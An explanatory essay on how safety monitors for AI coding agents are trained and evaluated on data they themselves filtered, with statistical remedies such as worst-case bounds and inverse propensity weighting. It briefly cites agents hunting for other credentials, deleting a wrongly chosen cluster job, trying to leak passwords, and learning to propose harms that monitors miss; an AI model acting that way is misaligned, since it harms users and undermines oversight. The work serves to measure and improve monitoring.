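# Safety monitors trained on data they have already filtered

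## How a monitor comes to choose its own evidence

A safety monitor is a program that checks what an AI system is about to do and stops actions that look dangerous. Most of these systems are agents, which are language models that write and run code, browse the web or operate other software with little supervision. Some monitors are lists of hand-written rules. A learned monitor is a model that scores every proposed action for harm. It blocks actions that score above a threshold and lets the rest run.

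Developers who want a monitor to make fewer mistakes naturally turn to its own history for examples, but the monitor's earlier decisions determined what that history contains. People can see what an action did only if the monitor let it run. Statisticians use the term "selective labels" for data in which the true outcome is available only for the cases that an earlier decision let through. Courts and lenders had this problem long before AI agents existed. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) makes the general point that the data for evaluating a new way of making decisions come from the decision system that people want to improve.

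### Once round the loop

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes auto mode, a learned monitor for Claude Code, the AI company's coding agent. The agent is the policy here, meaning the system that proposes actions. It might propose a command that deletes branches from a shared code repository. Most actions other than file reads and edits inside the project go to a classifier, a language model that reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. A fast first stage answers yes or no and leans toward blocking. A slower second stage reasons about whatever the first one flagged. If both stages flag the command, it doesn't run and the agent receives a denial. Otherwise it runs and deletes the branches.

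The remaining steps are slower and involve people. Someone notices an action's consequence or reads a log, then labels the action harmful or harmless. Developers collect these labels and use them to retrain the monitor, rewrite its instructions, extend its test set or move its threshold. They then deploy the updated monitor, and the next batch of labels depends on which actions it allows.

Wang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?*, describe the same cycle in general terms as predict, gate, execute and update. Their gate screens for usefulness instead of harm, using a model that needs little compute to estimate which computations are worth running, but the structure also applies to safety monitors. They call the gate's control over its own training data the most consequential technical limitation of the scheme.

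A monitor's decisions can also affect its later behavior through its users, without any retraining. Anthropic's documentation page *Configure auto mode* advises users to add an exception when the classifier keeps flagging a routine pattern, and after several blocks Claude Code offers to draft settings that describe the user's trusted systems. The same page explains how to add stricter rules. But users probably loosen the rules more than they tighten them, because a block interrupts their work, while a harmful action that runs unnoticed gives them no reason to change anything.

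### Ten thousand proposed actions

Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions, of which 200 are harmful. The monitor blocks 300 and passes 9,700.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 150 | 150 | 300 |
| Passed | 50 | 9,650 | 9,700 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Precision is the share of blocked actions that are harmful, which is 150 of 300, or 50%. Recall is the share of harmful actions that the monitor blocks, which is 150 of 200, or 75%. The false-negative rate is the share of harmful actions that the monitor lets through, which is 50 of 200, or 25%.

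A monitor is calibrated if about 30% of the actions it scores 0.3 turn out to be harmful, and likewise at every other score. A monitor can have good recall without being calibrated. If we halve every score and the blocking threshold, the monitor still blocks the same 300 actions, but anyone who reads the scores as probabilities, for example to decide how much human review to pay for, will underestimate the danger by half.

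Calculating any of these numbers requires knowing the truth about all 10,000 actions, or at least about a fair sample. A team running a live monitor rarely knows this. The information it does have depends on which of four problems has occurred, and people often confuse the four.

### Blocked actions have no outcome

*The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), by Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues, uses the example of bail. A court can observe whether a defendant fails to return only if the judge releases that defendant. Judges have reasons for detaining the people they do, so the released defendants are not a random sample of everyone who came before the court. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) gives an example from child welfare, where some outcomes, such as placement in foster care, appear only among the cases that an agency chose to investigate. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social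 Systems* (2025) remarks that a representative sample of the people a decision is meant for is rare in practice.

A monitor puts its developers in the same position. They see the lower row of the table, 50 harmful actions and 9,650 harmless ones, and they know that the monitor blocked 300 more, but not how many of those were harmful. The harm rate in the passed data is about 0.5%, a quarter of the true 2%. As far as the developers can tell, recall could be anywhere from zero, if all 300 blocked actions were harmless, to 86%, if all of them were harmful, and precision could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

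Passed data contains too little harm, and the 50 harmful actions in it are also unrepresentative. They ran because the monitor gave them low scores, so they all resembled ordinary work. The 150 that looked harmful contribute no outcomes. Auto mode shows what this resemblance can look like. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the dangerous operation, such as a forced overwrite of a repository's history, but had mistaken an earlier remark by the user for permission. A training set made from passed actions would contain many cases of ambiguous permission and very few of flagrant destruction.

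Filtering also distorts testing. If the current monitor is rerun at the same threshold on the data it passed, it catches none of the 50 harms there, because it would already have blocked any it could catch. Suppose a rival monitor would catch 30 of those 50 harms but only 60 of the 150 that the current monitor blocks. A test on the passed data would favor the rival, with 60% recall against 0%, even though its recall across all 200 harms is 45% and the current monitor's is 75%.

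The payments company Stripe had this problem with card fraud. When Stripe blocks a charge, it cannot find out whether the charge was fraudulent. In *Train, Evaluate, Repeat*, a talk about the company's detection system, Senthil Nathan explained that training only on the charges Stripe had let through would produce a data set short of fraud, and that new models would "forget" how to detect it. The better the old model was at catching a type of fraud, the fewer examples of it the new model would get.

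Two more terms make the difficulty exact. The propensity of an action is the probability that it was let through, or checked, and so became observable. Under a fixed threshold the propensity is one for every action that scores below it and zero for every action above. Averaged over the table, that comes to 98% for harmless actions and 25% for harmful ones, which is how a 2% harm rate shrinks to 0.5%. Wang and colleagues write the general relation as a product:

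share of the training data ∝ share of the proposed actions × propensity

Positivity is the condition that every kind of action of interest has a propensity above zero. A fixed threshold violates it, and collecting more data doesn't help, because actions with no chance of running will never appear in the data. Adding randomness doesn't always fix this. Wang and colleagues point out that a gate can choose at random among the candidates it admits and still leave every suppressed candidate with no chance of running. Some of the candidates the gate would otherwise suppress have to run, or someone has to check them by other means.

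Calibration has the same gap. If the monitor blocks actions that score above 0.4, its scores can be compared with observed frequencies only up to 0.4, because blocked actions have no observed outcomes.

### People check only what the monitor flags

Now suppose reviewers can always tell whether an action is harmful, but only have time to check the ones the monitor flags. They open the 300 blocked actions, find 150 harmful, and correctly report a precision of 50%. They can't report recall, because the 50 misses are among the 9,700 actions that nobody opened. If they count every unopened action as harmless, they get a recall of 100%. Medical statisticians call this verification bias. It distorts measured accuracy when only some cases, usually the flagged ones, are checked against the truth.

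The visible row has switched.

| Cell | Actions | Visible when blocked actions have no outcome? | Visible when people review only flagged actions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked, harmful | 150 | No | Yes |
| Blocked, harmless | 150 | No | Yes |
| Passed, harmful | 50 | Yes, if the harm comes to light | No |
| Passed, harmless | 9,650 | Yes | No |

Reviewing only flagged actions can also reward the wrong change. Suppose the team raises the threshold, and the monitor now blocks 100 actions, 90 of them harmful. Precision rises from 50% to 90%, the reviewers have a third of the work, and every figure they can compute improves, even though the number of harmful actions the monitor misses has risen from 50 to 110.

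A monitor that blocks nothing and only raises alerts has the same problem if people read only the alerts.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) includes an analysis of real use. From May to June 2026, the company had a model grade the harm in sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for turned up in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and in 2.4% of those with auto mode. The comparison extends to all sessions only if the pipeline flags equally well, and equally often, in both modes, and it doesn't measure how much harm the unflagged sessions held.

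Human attention can also act as the filter. For its earlier test of auto mode on real misbehaviour, Anthropic used 52 actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The classifier missed 17% of them, about nine actions, and with so few cases, sampling error alone means the true rate could be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%. More cases of the same kind wouldn't solve a second problem, which is that an action could enter the set only if someone noticed it, and people notice few. When Anthropic later had a dangerous command planted in the sessions of 1,053 paid testers, the testers refused it 13.6% of the time. Employees may well be more alert than paid testers, but harmful actions that nobody noticed are missing from the 52, and the classifier's miss rate on those could be higher.

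### The steps that would have followed

A bail decision is more or less a single event, but an agent's task is a long sequence of steps, and a block at step five removes everything that would have come after it. *Ground(less) Truth* distinguishes selective labels, where a decision determines which outcomes anyone observes, from what it calls intervention effects, where the decision also changes what happens next and people see only what happened under the decision actually taken.

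Automated driving offers a well-documented example, with a human as the monitor. In 2019 Waymo tested its self-driving cars around Phoenix with trained operators who could take over at any moment. Once an operator took over, no one could observe what the car would have done. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, simulated what would have happened. They ran the same version of the driving software from the moment of the takeover and checked whether the simulated car's path crossed the recorded path of anyone else.

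That check isn't enough, because the other road users were reacting to what the operator did. Schwall and colleagues give the example of a car that slows for a pedestrian on the pavement. The operator sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross, takes over and resumes speed, so the driver behind has no reason to brake. In a simple replay, the car slows but the recorded car behind it doesn't, and the result is a collision that a real driver would have avoided. So wherever paths crossed, Waymo replaced the recorded behaviour with a model of how people brake and swerve.

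More than 99.9% of takeovers led to no simulated contact, but the rare exceptions made up 29 of the 47 contacts in the final count. Counting only the 18 that really happened would have left out more than half. Schwall and colleagues describe the simulations as informative but not definitive, and these covered only a few seconds of driving, whereas an agent's unfinished task might have run for hours and involved other people and other software.

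Blocking an action hides the agent's later proposals as well as the action's outcome. In one incident in Anthropic's internal log, an agent hit a login error and began searching the machine for other credentials. If a monitor blocks that search, nobody learns whether the agent would have used what it found, for instance on a production database. That worse action would be missing from the 10,000 because the agent never got far enough to propose it. It would also be missing from the 200 harmful proposals, which were counted with the monitor on.

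### The policy responds

When a monitor blocks an action, it prevents one continuation and prompts another. In *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computers, a guardrail model returns a short explanation with each block, and the agent proposes a revised action from the same state, up to a fixed number of retries. According to *Auto-review*, OpenAI's documentation for a similar monitor in the coding agent Codex, the main agent must respond to a denial by finding a materially safer path or stopping to ask the user. Auto mode gives the agent much the same instructions, also tells it not to try to work around the block, and hands control to a person after three denials in a row or 20 in a session.

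All this is sensible engineering, but it changes what the counts mean. Suppose the 150 harmful actions that were blocked came from 50 harmful plans, each of which the agent tried three times before giving up, while the 50 misses came from 50 separate plans. Recall is still 75% when measured by action, but it is 50% when measured by plan.

A performative effect is a change in the predicted behaviour caused by deploying the predictor. Retries are a short-term example. Over a longer period, developers may train the agent on sessions that include denials, and the agent may come to propose fewer harmful actions, or harmful actions that are harder to recognise. Blocks become less frequent in both cases, so a lower count doesn't show which one happened. The agent's response also differs from the lost continuation because it can occur without a block. An agent that has learned what the monitor stops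 may behave differently from the first step of a session. The continuation, which is whatever the agent would have done next, is lost after a block even if the agent has no memory and learns nothing from the denial.

### A logged proposal is not an observed outcome

The text of a blocked action usually survives, but there are no consequences to record because the action never ran. Claude Code lists denials under a heading for recently denied actions, and developers can attach a program that receives the exact input the classifier refused. Anthropic notes that the list omits actions denied because the classifier failed to return a verdict.

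How much this matters depends on the harm. If an agent tries to send a machine's passwords to an unknown web address, the command alone shows the harm, and a reviewer loses little by never seeing the result. In another incident from Anthropic's log, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent looked through the jobs on a shared cluster, picked the closest name and tried to delete it. Whether that would have destroyed a colleague's work depends on who owned the job, which the command doesn't show. A person or a language model can still label the proposal, but the label is then a judgement about what would have happened.

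A reviewer can often tell most of what a blocked command would have done by reading it, whereas a court can't tell from a detained defendant's file whether that person would have returned to court. But the passed row is less reliable than it looks, because the 9,650 actions in its harmless cell are those with no known harm so far. A password left in a public file, for example, may not be misused until months later.

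### Where the loop does not close

Many monitors do not influence the data used to train or test them. Wang and colleagues describe the static cascade, in which developers train a small model once and never feed it the outcomes of the cases it sends onward. According to *LiSA* (2026), which proposes a way to adapt guardrails after release, developers specify most agent guardrails before deployment and leave them largely unchanged. There is no circularity if the training examples came from somewhere else and nobody updates or tests the monitor on its own traffic. The monitor may still be poor, and it may get worse as the agents it watches change, but its past decisions play no part in that.

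All of those conditions matter. Testing a fixed monitor on the actions it passed biases the measured accuracy. Feedback can also change a monitor's decisions without retraining. *LiSA* keeps the underlying guardrail fixed and improves its decisions using occasional user reports, but users can only report what they notice.

Developers can avoid this problem in testing by using cases whose correct labels are known independently of the monitor. In the study with paid testers, auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. That figure doesn't depend on the monitor's own judgment of which commands were dangerous, because the researchers had chosen them to be dangerous. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, Apollo tested it again on a set of attacks that Anthropic never had access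 to. Across both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. OpenAI's reviewer approved 99.1% of the internal requests that reached it. The company says on its alignment blog that its own traffic contains too few of the rare dangerous situations, so it measures recall on synthetic ones.

Constructed cases may not resemble real harms. Anthropic warns against reading the 7% as a miss rate for ordinary use, since the attacks were more malicious than anything the agent would do unprompted. In the company's earlier test, the classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data and 17% of the 52 real actions. The two sets cover different kinds of harm, which may explain part of the gap.

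## What can and cannot be inferred from filtered data

*Identification Problems in the Social Sciences* (1992), by the economist Charles Manski, distinguishes statistical problems, which come from having too small a sample, from identification problems, which would remain even with an unlimited one. A team that has seen 50 harmful actions among 9,700 passed ones has a statistical problem, and a few more months of logs would give a precise estimate of the harm rate among passed actions. The team's ignorance about the 300 blocked actions is an identification problem, because more logs would only add more blocked actions with unknown outcomes.

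### What the log reveals

Let X stand for everything the log records about a proposed action, such as the command, the user's messages and the monitor's score. Let Y be 1 if the action would cause harm when run, and 0 otherwise. Let O be 1 if somebody observes the outcome. To keep things simple, suppose that every passed action eventually reveals its outcome and no blocked action does. The probability of harm for actions with features X is then

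P(Y=1 | X) = P(Y=1 | X, O=1) × P(O=1 | X) + P(Y=1 | X, O=0) × P(O=0 | X)

A long enough log gives three of the four quantities on the right-hand side, but it contains no information about P(Y=1 | X, O=0), the harm rate among blocked actions with features X.

A monitor trained on the log learns P(Y=1 | X, O=1), the probability that an action is harmful given that the previous monitor already judged it safe. Its developers want to know whether an action is harmful regardless of the previous monitor's judgment. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, make the same point about models trained on human decisions.

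Analysts can recover harm rates for the whole stream from filtered data if two conditions hold. The first is independence, which statisticians call "missing at random" and which means that, among actions with the same features X, the observed ones are harmful as often as the unobserved ones. The second is positivity, which means that actions with every relevant X have some chance of being observed. Analysts can then estimate the overall rates by giving more weight to the kinds of action that rarely ran.

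Logged data cannot refute the independence assumption, because the blocked actions could always have the same harm rate as the passed actions with the same features. Manski (2003) calls such assumptions non-refutable in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*. Positivity is easier to check, since a team can look for kinds of action that never ran.

### A hard threshold

If the features X include the monitor's score, a fixed threshold trivially satisfies independence, because the score alone determines whether an action is blocked. But it completely violates positivity. No action above the threshold runs, so no blocked action can be compared with a passed action that has the same features.

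Standard corrections for sample selection often fail even when there are no hidden variables, because they assume that every case had some chance of entering the sample. De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that this assumption is rarely reasonable under selective labels, because the decision that hides the outcome is itself a prediction of the outcome. The cases that look clearest to the decision-maker never get a label. They give the example of New Hampshire, where people arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial. If courts never release such defendants, court data can't show what they would do if released.

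Leaving the score out of X and grouping actions by type of command instead replaces a failure of positivity with a failure of independence. Most groups would then contain both passed and blocked actions, so positivity would appear to hold. But within each group, the blocked actions have higher scores, and if the score predicts harm at all, they are harmful more often. Judging by the output alone, I think this is worse, because the calculation now produces an estimate when it should produce none.

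 The blank was at least honest about how little the log contains.

De-Arteaga and colleagues propose using expert opinion to supply the missing labels. Where experts almost always make the same decision about a kind of case, they treat that decision as the true label and add those cases to the training data. They tried this on data from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports to investigate, and used only the first report about each of 47,305 children. The hotline's filter is the reverse of a monitor's, because outcomes exist only for the reports that looked worrying.

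In a version of the data with partly simulated labels, workers confidently and correctly dismissed some reports. A model trained only on investigated reports overestimated the risk of the dismissed ones, and this error was visible only when the test set included them. With the real labels, including such reports made little difference, probably because workers had dismissed few reports with high confidence.

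The remedy is circular for a monitor if the monitor itself is treated as the expert. Agreement among call workers is some evidence that they are right, because they could have disagreed, but a fixed model's agreement with itself is guaranteed and so is not evidence. In the running example, treating every block as a confirmed harm would put the monitor's precision at 100% when it is actually 50%, and the next version would learn to repeat all 150 false alarms. Judgments from people who read the blocked commands independently would be closer to what the method requires.

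### Information the log leaves out

Among actions that look the same in the log, the assumption that blocking is independent of harm is most doubtful when a person or a second filter also decides what runs. Suppose an agent asks its user to approve 100 branch deletions that look identical in the log. The user approves 80, of which 4 turn out to be harmful, and refuses 20. If refusals are missing at random, the refused deletions have the same 5% harm rate, so 5 of the 100 would be harmful. But the user may have refused because they recognised a colleague's branch. If 15 of the 20 would have destroyed someone's work, 19 of the 100 would be harmful, and the log would be the same as in the first case.

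Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, use the term "soft information" for what a decision-maker knows but the data doesn't record, and mention interviews, documents and unlogged history as sources. Balachandar, Garg and Pierson (2024), in *Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing*, give the example of a doctor who orders a test because the patient is visibly in pain, though the medical record doesn't mention the pain.

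When a monitor works alone, its developers can save every input it read, which is an advantage over studying doctors and judges. They can also guarantee independence by using a rule that decides at random, with probabilities that depend only on recorded features, so that its decisions can't carry hidden information about harm. Liu and colleagues note that positivity is still a separate requirement, so the probabilities must never reach zero.

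Analysts who can't rule out hidden information can assume a limit on its influence. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) bounds a predictor's recall according to the assumed strength of that influence. But analysts need a basis for choosing the limit. In the deletion example, an analyst who allowed refused actions to be up to three times as harmful as approved ones would put the total at 7 or fewer, far short of 19.

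### Predictions past the threshold

A model trained on passed actions will still produce a prediction for a blocked one. Suppose the harm rate among passed actions rises from almost zero at a score of zero to 20% just below the threshold. One model might continue the rise and predict 150 harmful actions among the 300 blocked, while another might hold the rate at 20% and predict 60. Both fit the passed actions equally well, so testing them on held-out passed actions doesn't help to choose between them.

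Manski writes that ordinary tests can find a model's errors where there are data, but a failure outside that region is "inherently not detectable". Assuming that risk changes smoothly with the score isn't enough to infer the risk of blocked actions. Smoothness implies that actions close to the threshold have similar risks, but it doesn't specify how close or how similar. People who disagree about blocked actions can argue about which model is more plausible, or they can collect outcomes for those actions.

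### Heckman's correction

In 1979 the economist James Heckman published a correction that goes further by modelling the selection along with the outcome. In its usual form it has two equations:

Y = Xβ + e

O = 1 if Wγ + u > 0

W contains the recorded features that affect whether anyone observes the outcome, while β and γ are weights to estimate. The terms e and u are unrecorded influences on the outcome and on the selection. The model assumes that they follow a joint normal distribution, independent of the recorded features, with correlation ρ. The standard deviation of u is set at 1 and that of e is σ. The average outcome among observed cases is then

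E[Y | X, W, O=1] = Xβ + ρσ × φ(Wγ) / Φ(Wγ)

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ its cumulative distribution. The ratio at the end is large for cases that had little chance of being observed. Such a case must have had an unusual push from u, and if ρ isn't zero, the push also carries information about the outcome. The analyst first fits a model of which cases get observed, then calculates the ratio for each one and adds it to the regression as an extra variable. With the distortion accounted for, Xβ gives predictions for everyone.

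Manski points out that the method can separate the two terms only because one is linear in the features and the other is curved. If the true relation between features and outcome is itself curved, the regression can wrongly attribute that curve to selection. By the early 1980s several economists had found that the estimates were sensitive to departures from the assumed normal distribution. Balachandar and colleagues describe the model as only weakly identified when it relies on functional form alone. Identification is stronger if W includes a variable that affects observation but not harm.

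Heckman's model fits safety monitors badly. Harm is often a yes-or-no outcome, and Balachandar and colleagues note that the yes-or-no versions of the model are harder to fit and may not recover the right parameters without further constraints. A hard threshold causes a more basic problem because it leaves no role for u. Every passed action was certain to run, so the ratio is zero and the correction disappears, leaving only a straight line fitted to the passed actions and extended past the threshold. Heckman's method is more useful where human approval decides what runs, since people's decisions vary among actions that look alike in the log.

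### Worst-case bounds

Manski (1989), in *Anatomy of the Selection Problem*, took the opposite approach and asked what follows from knowing only the range of possible outcomes. The unknown harm rate among blocked actions must be somewhere between 0 and 1. Putting in each extreme gives

P(Y=1, O=1) ≤ P(Y=1) ≤ P(Y=1, O=1) + P(O=0)

In the running example, the lower limit is 50 harmful actions in 10,000, or 0.5%. The upper limit counts all 300 blocked actions as harmful too, which gives 350, or 3.5%. The width of the interval equals the share of actions that the monitor blocked, and narrowing it requires further assumptions.

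Recall is much harder to estimate. If h of the 300 blocked actions are harmful, recall is h / (h + 50), which gives the earlier range of 0% to 86%. The range is wide because the blocked actions, though only 3% of all proposals, could include most of the harmful ones. A team can therefore know its overall harm rate to within three percentage points but know very little about its monitor's recall. The monitor does miss at least 14% of harmful actions, because recall cannot exceed 86% even if all 300 blocked actions are harmful.

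Manski shows that when an outcome has no upper limit, even a small share of missing cases makes its average impossible to bound. A team can therefore bound the share of actions that are harmful, but it can't bound the average damage from an action unless it assumes a limit on the damage that one blocked action could have done. The median still has finite bounds as long as more than half of the outcomes are visible.

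### What an assumption buys

Suppose the monitor's threshold is 0.4, and the actions it blocks score 0.6 on average and at most 0.8. Of 100 passed actions just under the threshold, 20 were harmful, and for simplicity we treat that 20% as exact. The monitor's true recall is 75%, but the team doesn't know this.

| Assumption | Harmful among the 300 blocked | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 300 | 0% to 86% |
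| Risk never falls as the score rises | 60 to 300 | 55% to 86% |
| Risk also rises by at most 20 points per 0.1 of score | 60 to 180 | 55% to 78% |
| Risk also rises by at most 10 points per 0.1 of score | 60 to 120 | 55% to 71% |
| Blocked actions are harmful as often as passed ones | 1 or 2 | about 3% |
| Between 1.5% and 2.5% of all proposals are harmful | 100 to 200 | 67% to 80% |

The second row makes the modest assumption that risk doesn't fall as scores rise above the threshold. If actions just under the threshold are harmful 20% of the time, then at least 60 of the 300 blocked actions were harmful. The assumption could be wrong, because a monitor might give its highest scores to commands that look alarming but are usually routine, such as deleting a temporary folder.

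The next two rows limit how fast risk can change. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (Khan, Saveski and Ugander, 2023) develops this approach in detail. The stricter limit gives a narrow interval that excludes the true recall. The team would have no warning, because the risk below the threshold might well rise more slowly than the limit allows. Manski calls the general trade-off the Law of Decreasing Credibility: stronger assumptions give stronger conclusions that people have less reason to believe. The fifth row shows the extreme case, an exact answer with a very large error.

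Khan and colleagues recommend trying a range of limits to see how much the conclusion depends on them. Data that passed the filter can show that a limit is too strict, but not that it is loose enough. In a test on a standard data set with some outcomes artificially hidden, samples of 3,000 or more almost always contradicted the strictest limit, which would have narrowed the answer most. With 10,000 records, the two loosest limits gave intervals that contained the true value about 98% of the time. However, under the loosest limit, two cases that differed by 0.2 on a single feature, on a scale from 0 to 1, placed no restriction on each other.

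The last row uses outside knowledge of the total, an idea Balachandar and colleagues tested on records of 54,746 British women aged 45 or under. About half had a mammogram within ten years, and 3% of those were diagnosed with breast cancer. Without assumptions about the untested women, the overall rate could be anywhere from about 1.5% to 50%. According to public-health statistics, the overall rate is about 2%, which implies a rate of roughly 1% among the untested women.

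Without the overall cancer rate, their model predicted that risk rises with age and then falls, which contradicts established medical evidence. The error arose because young women who get tested tend to be at unusually high risk. Supplying the overall rate corrected the trend. A similar figure would help developers of monitors, but nobody publishes national statistics on how often coding agents propose something harmful, and the rate probably changes with every new model.

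A second monitor can also narrow the interval. Suppose another team runs the same agent on the same kind of work with a higher threshold. Its monitor blocks 100 actions in 10,000 and lets 110 harmful ones through, so the total number of harmful actions must be between 110 and 210. If both agents propose harmful actions equally often, the first team's total must also fall in that range, and its monitor's recall must be between 55% and 76%. Manski shows that such an assumption narrows the range to exactly the overlap between the intervals. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) applies the idea to cases assigned to different people. Unlike the missing-at-random assumption, this one can be disproved by the data, because the intervals must overlap if it is true. It would also be false if the agents behaved differently under a stricter monitor.

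### Choosing between monitors without the missing outcomes

A team deciding whether to replace its monitor may not need to know either monitor's recall. Suppose a rival would catch 30 of the 50 harmful actions that the current monitor passed. If the rival would release fewer than 30 of the actions that the current monitor blocked, it would catch more harmful actions in total, even if all the actions it released were harmful. The rival in the earlier example missed 90 of the harmful actions that the current monitor blocked, so it would release at least 90, and the team can't tell from the log which monitor is better.

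Liu and colleagues extend this reasoning to accuracy and fairness together. They study the frontier, which is the set of decision rules that nobody could make more accurate for either of two groups, or more equal between them, without making them worse on another of these measures. A monitor's developers might compare users who write in English with everyone else. Accuracy here means the share of correct decisions, and fairness means that the monitor blocks both groups at similar rates.

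With outcomes missing, nobody knows exactly where the frontier is. Liu and colleagues prove that it is enough to check the case in which every missing outcome agrees with the current rule's decision, which is the hardest case for any alternative rule. If the current rule falls short of the frontier even then, they can construct a single alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are. They also calculate how large an improvement this alternative guarantees, and show that no other rule at least as fair as the current one can guarantee more. If the current rule is on the frontier in the case they check, the data can't rule out that it is on the actual frontier.

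These results don't cover a monitor with a hard threshold, because they require some observed outcomes, both good and bad, for every kind of case, and a hard threshold leaves no observed outcomes above it. If outcomes are missing at random and positivity holds, Liu and colleagues can locate the frontier exactly for a wider range of measures, but a hard threshold violates positivity. They have not yet published an application to real data.

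Developers can still use the simpler worst-case argument to show from the log that such a monitor should block a recognisable group of passed actions, if that group turns out to be mostly harmful. They can't show from the log alone that the monitor should release anything it now blocks, because all of those actions might have been harmful.

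## Estimating a monitor's performance from logged decisions

If a monitor randomly allows a few actions it would otherwise block, its developers see some of the outcomes they would not see under a fixed threshold. They can use these outcomes to estimate how many harmful actions the monitor catches and how a different monitor would have done on the same work. Off-policy evaluation means estimating how a new decision rule would perform from records made under an old one. Much of the recent work on it comes from online advertising and recommendation, where a random choice might lose a click. A safety monitor can safely use only limited randomness, because a random choice might destroy a production database.

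### Inverse propensity weighting

Suppose the team releases each of the 300 blocked actions with probability 10%, regardless of what the action is. About 30 of them run, and about 15 of those turn out to be harmful. Each harmful action had a 10% chance of running, so the team counts each one that ran as ten and estimates that 150 of the 300 were harmful.

The statisticians Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published the general form of this calculation in 1952. Let pᵢ be the propensity of action i, and let Y and O mark harm and observation as before. The estimated number of harmful actions is

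H = Σ Oᵢ Yᵢ / pᵢ

This estimate is unbiased, meaning it is right on average over repeated random draws. Whether action i would do harm doesn't depend on the draw, so Yᵢ is fixed. Oᵢ equals 1 with probability pᵢ, so the average value of OᵢYᵢ/pᵢ is pᵢYᵢ/pᵢ, which is Yᵢ. Adding these averages over all the actions gives the true number of harmful ones. If pᵢ is zero for a harmful action, that action never enters the sum and the proof fails.

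Passed actions have a propensity of one, so each counts once. The team adds the 50 harmful actions it passed to the estimated 150, for a total of 200, and gets a recall of 150/200, or 75%.

The same released actions can also test other monitors. Let π(Xᵢ) be 1 if a rival monitor would let action i run and 0 if it would block it. The harm that the rival would let through is then

H(π) = Σ π(Xᵢ) Oᵢ Yᵢ / pᵢ

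The rival from the earlier example would pass 20 of the 50 harmful actions that the current monitor passed, and 90 of the 150 that it blocked. It would therefore miss 110 harmful actions, compared with the current monitor's 50, but we couldn't learn this from the log alone. If 10% of blocked actions are released, about 9 of the 90 run, and the estimate of the rival's misses averages 110. The rival would wrongly look better less than 1% of the time. If only 1% are released, there is a 40% chance that none of the 90 runs, in which case the rival looks better.

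The method depends on having the right propensities, which are hard to get when an agent can retry. Suppose the agent proposes the same harmful command up to three times, and the monitor draws a new random number each time, giving the command a 10% chance of running on each try. The command then has a 27% chance of running overall, so a team that counts each one that runs as ten will estimate an average of 2.7 harmful commands for every real one. Reusing the first draw for every repeat avoids the problem.

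Later filters can also change the propensities. *Beyond IPS* (Malmir, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) describes advertising systems in which steps such as caching and audience targeting make unlogged changes to what users see after the ranking model has chosen, so the propensities cannot be worked out afterwards. A coding agent has the same problem if a user or a hand-written rule can still stop an action that the monitor released. Developers need to log the release probability and every later decision as they happen.

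### The price of precision

A single estimate can be far off even when the estimator is unbiased. Each harmful blocked action adds (1 − p)/p to the variance, so with 150 of them the standard deviation is √(150(1 − p)/p).

| Share of blocked actions released | Harmful actions that run, on average | Standard deviation of the estimate of 150 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5 | 122 |
| 5% | 7.5 | 53 |
| 10% | 15 | 37 |
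| 25% | 37.5 | 21 |
| 50% | 75 | 12 |

At 10%, estimates within one standard deviation of the true recall range from 69% to 79%. This is much narrower than the range of 0% to 86% from the log alone, but it requires letting about 15 harmful actions through. At 1%, the estimate is close to useless.

In the table, the standard deviation as a fraction of the true number is √((1 − p)/m), where p is the release rate and m is the expected number of harmful actions released. When the release rate is low, halving the error therefore requires releasing about four times as many harmful actions. Releasing 1% for ten times as long gives about the same relative precision as releasing 10%, and it causes the same 15 harms over a longer period.

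For a given amount of expected damage, the variance of the count is smallest when an action's release rate is inversely proportional to the square root of the damage it could do. An action that could do 100 times the damage would run a tenth as often. The acceptable rate for the worst actions is probably zero, in which case weighting gives no information about the actions the monitor most needs to catch.

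In *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026) work out how likely a recommendation system should be to choose each recommendation when collecting a log. In one simulation with 10,000 possible recommendations, 1,000 records from a system that chose at random among the ten with the highest predicted success were as informative as 100,000 from a system that chose uniformly at random among all of them. When the success rates are known, the best probability for each recommendation is proportional to the new policy's probability of choosing it multiplied by the square root of its success rate. Collecting a log this way also yields at least as many clicks as running the new policy would.

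This last advantage becomes a disadvantage for a monitor, because the outcome the team is counting is harm. If the team can release only a fixed number of actions, it learns the most by releasing those most likely to be harmful.

Douglas and colleagues also derive a minimum probability above which sampling an action is sure to reduce the error. For the 300 blocked actions, it is about 0.7%. Below that rate, the weighted estimate has a larger typical error than assuming that none of the blocked actions was harmful. The team learns nothing from that assumption, but it learns little more from a release rate this low, which still lets an occasional harmful action run.

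### Taming the weights

With a 1% release, there is a 22% chance that no harmful action runs, which makes the estimate zero. There is also a 6% chance that four or more run, which gives an estimate of at least 400 harmful actions in a set of only 300 actions.

The self-normalised form of weighting rules out the second absurdity. It divides by the total weight that actually turned up. Over the 300 blocked actions, the estimate is

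H = 300 × Σ (OᵢYᵢ/pᵢ) / Σ (Oᵢ/pᵢ)

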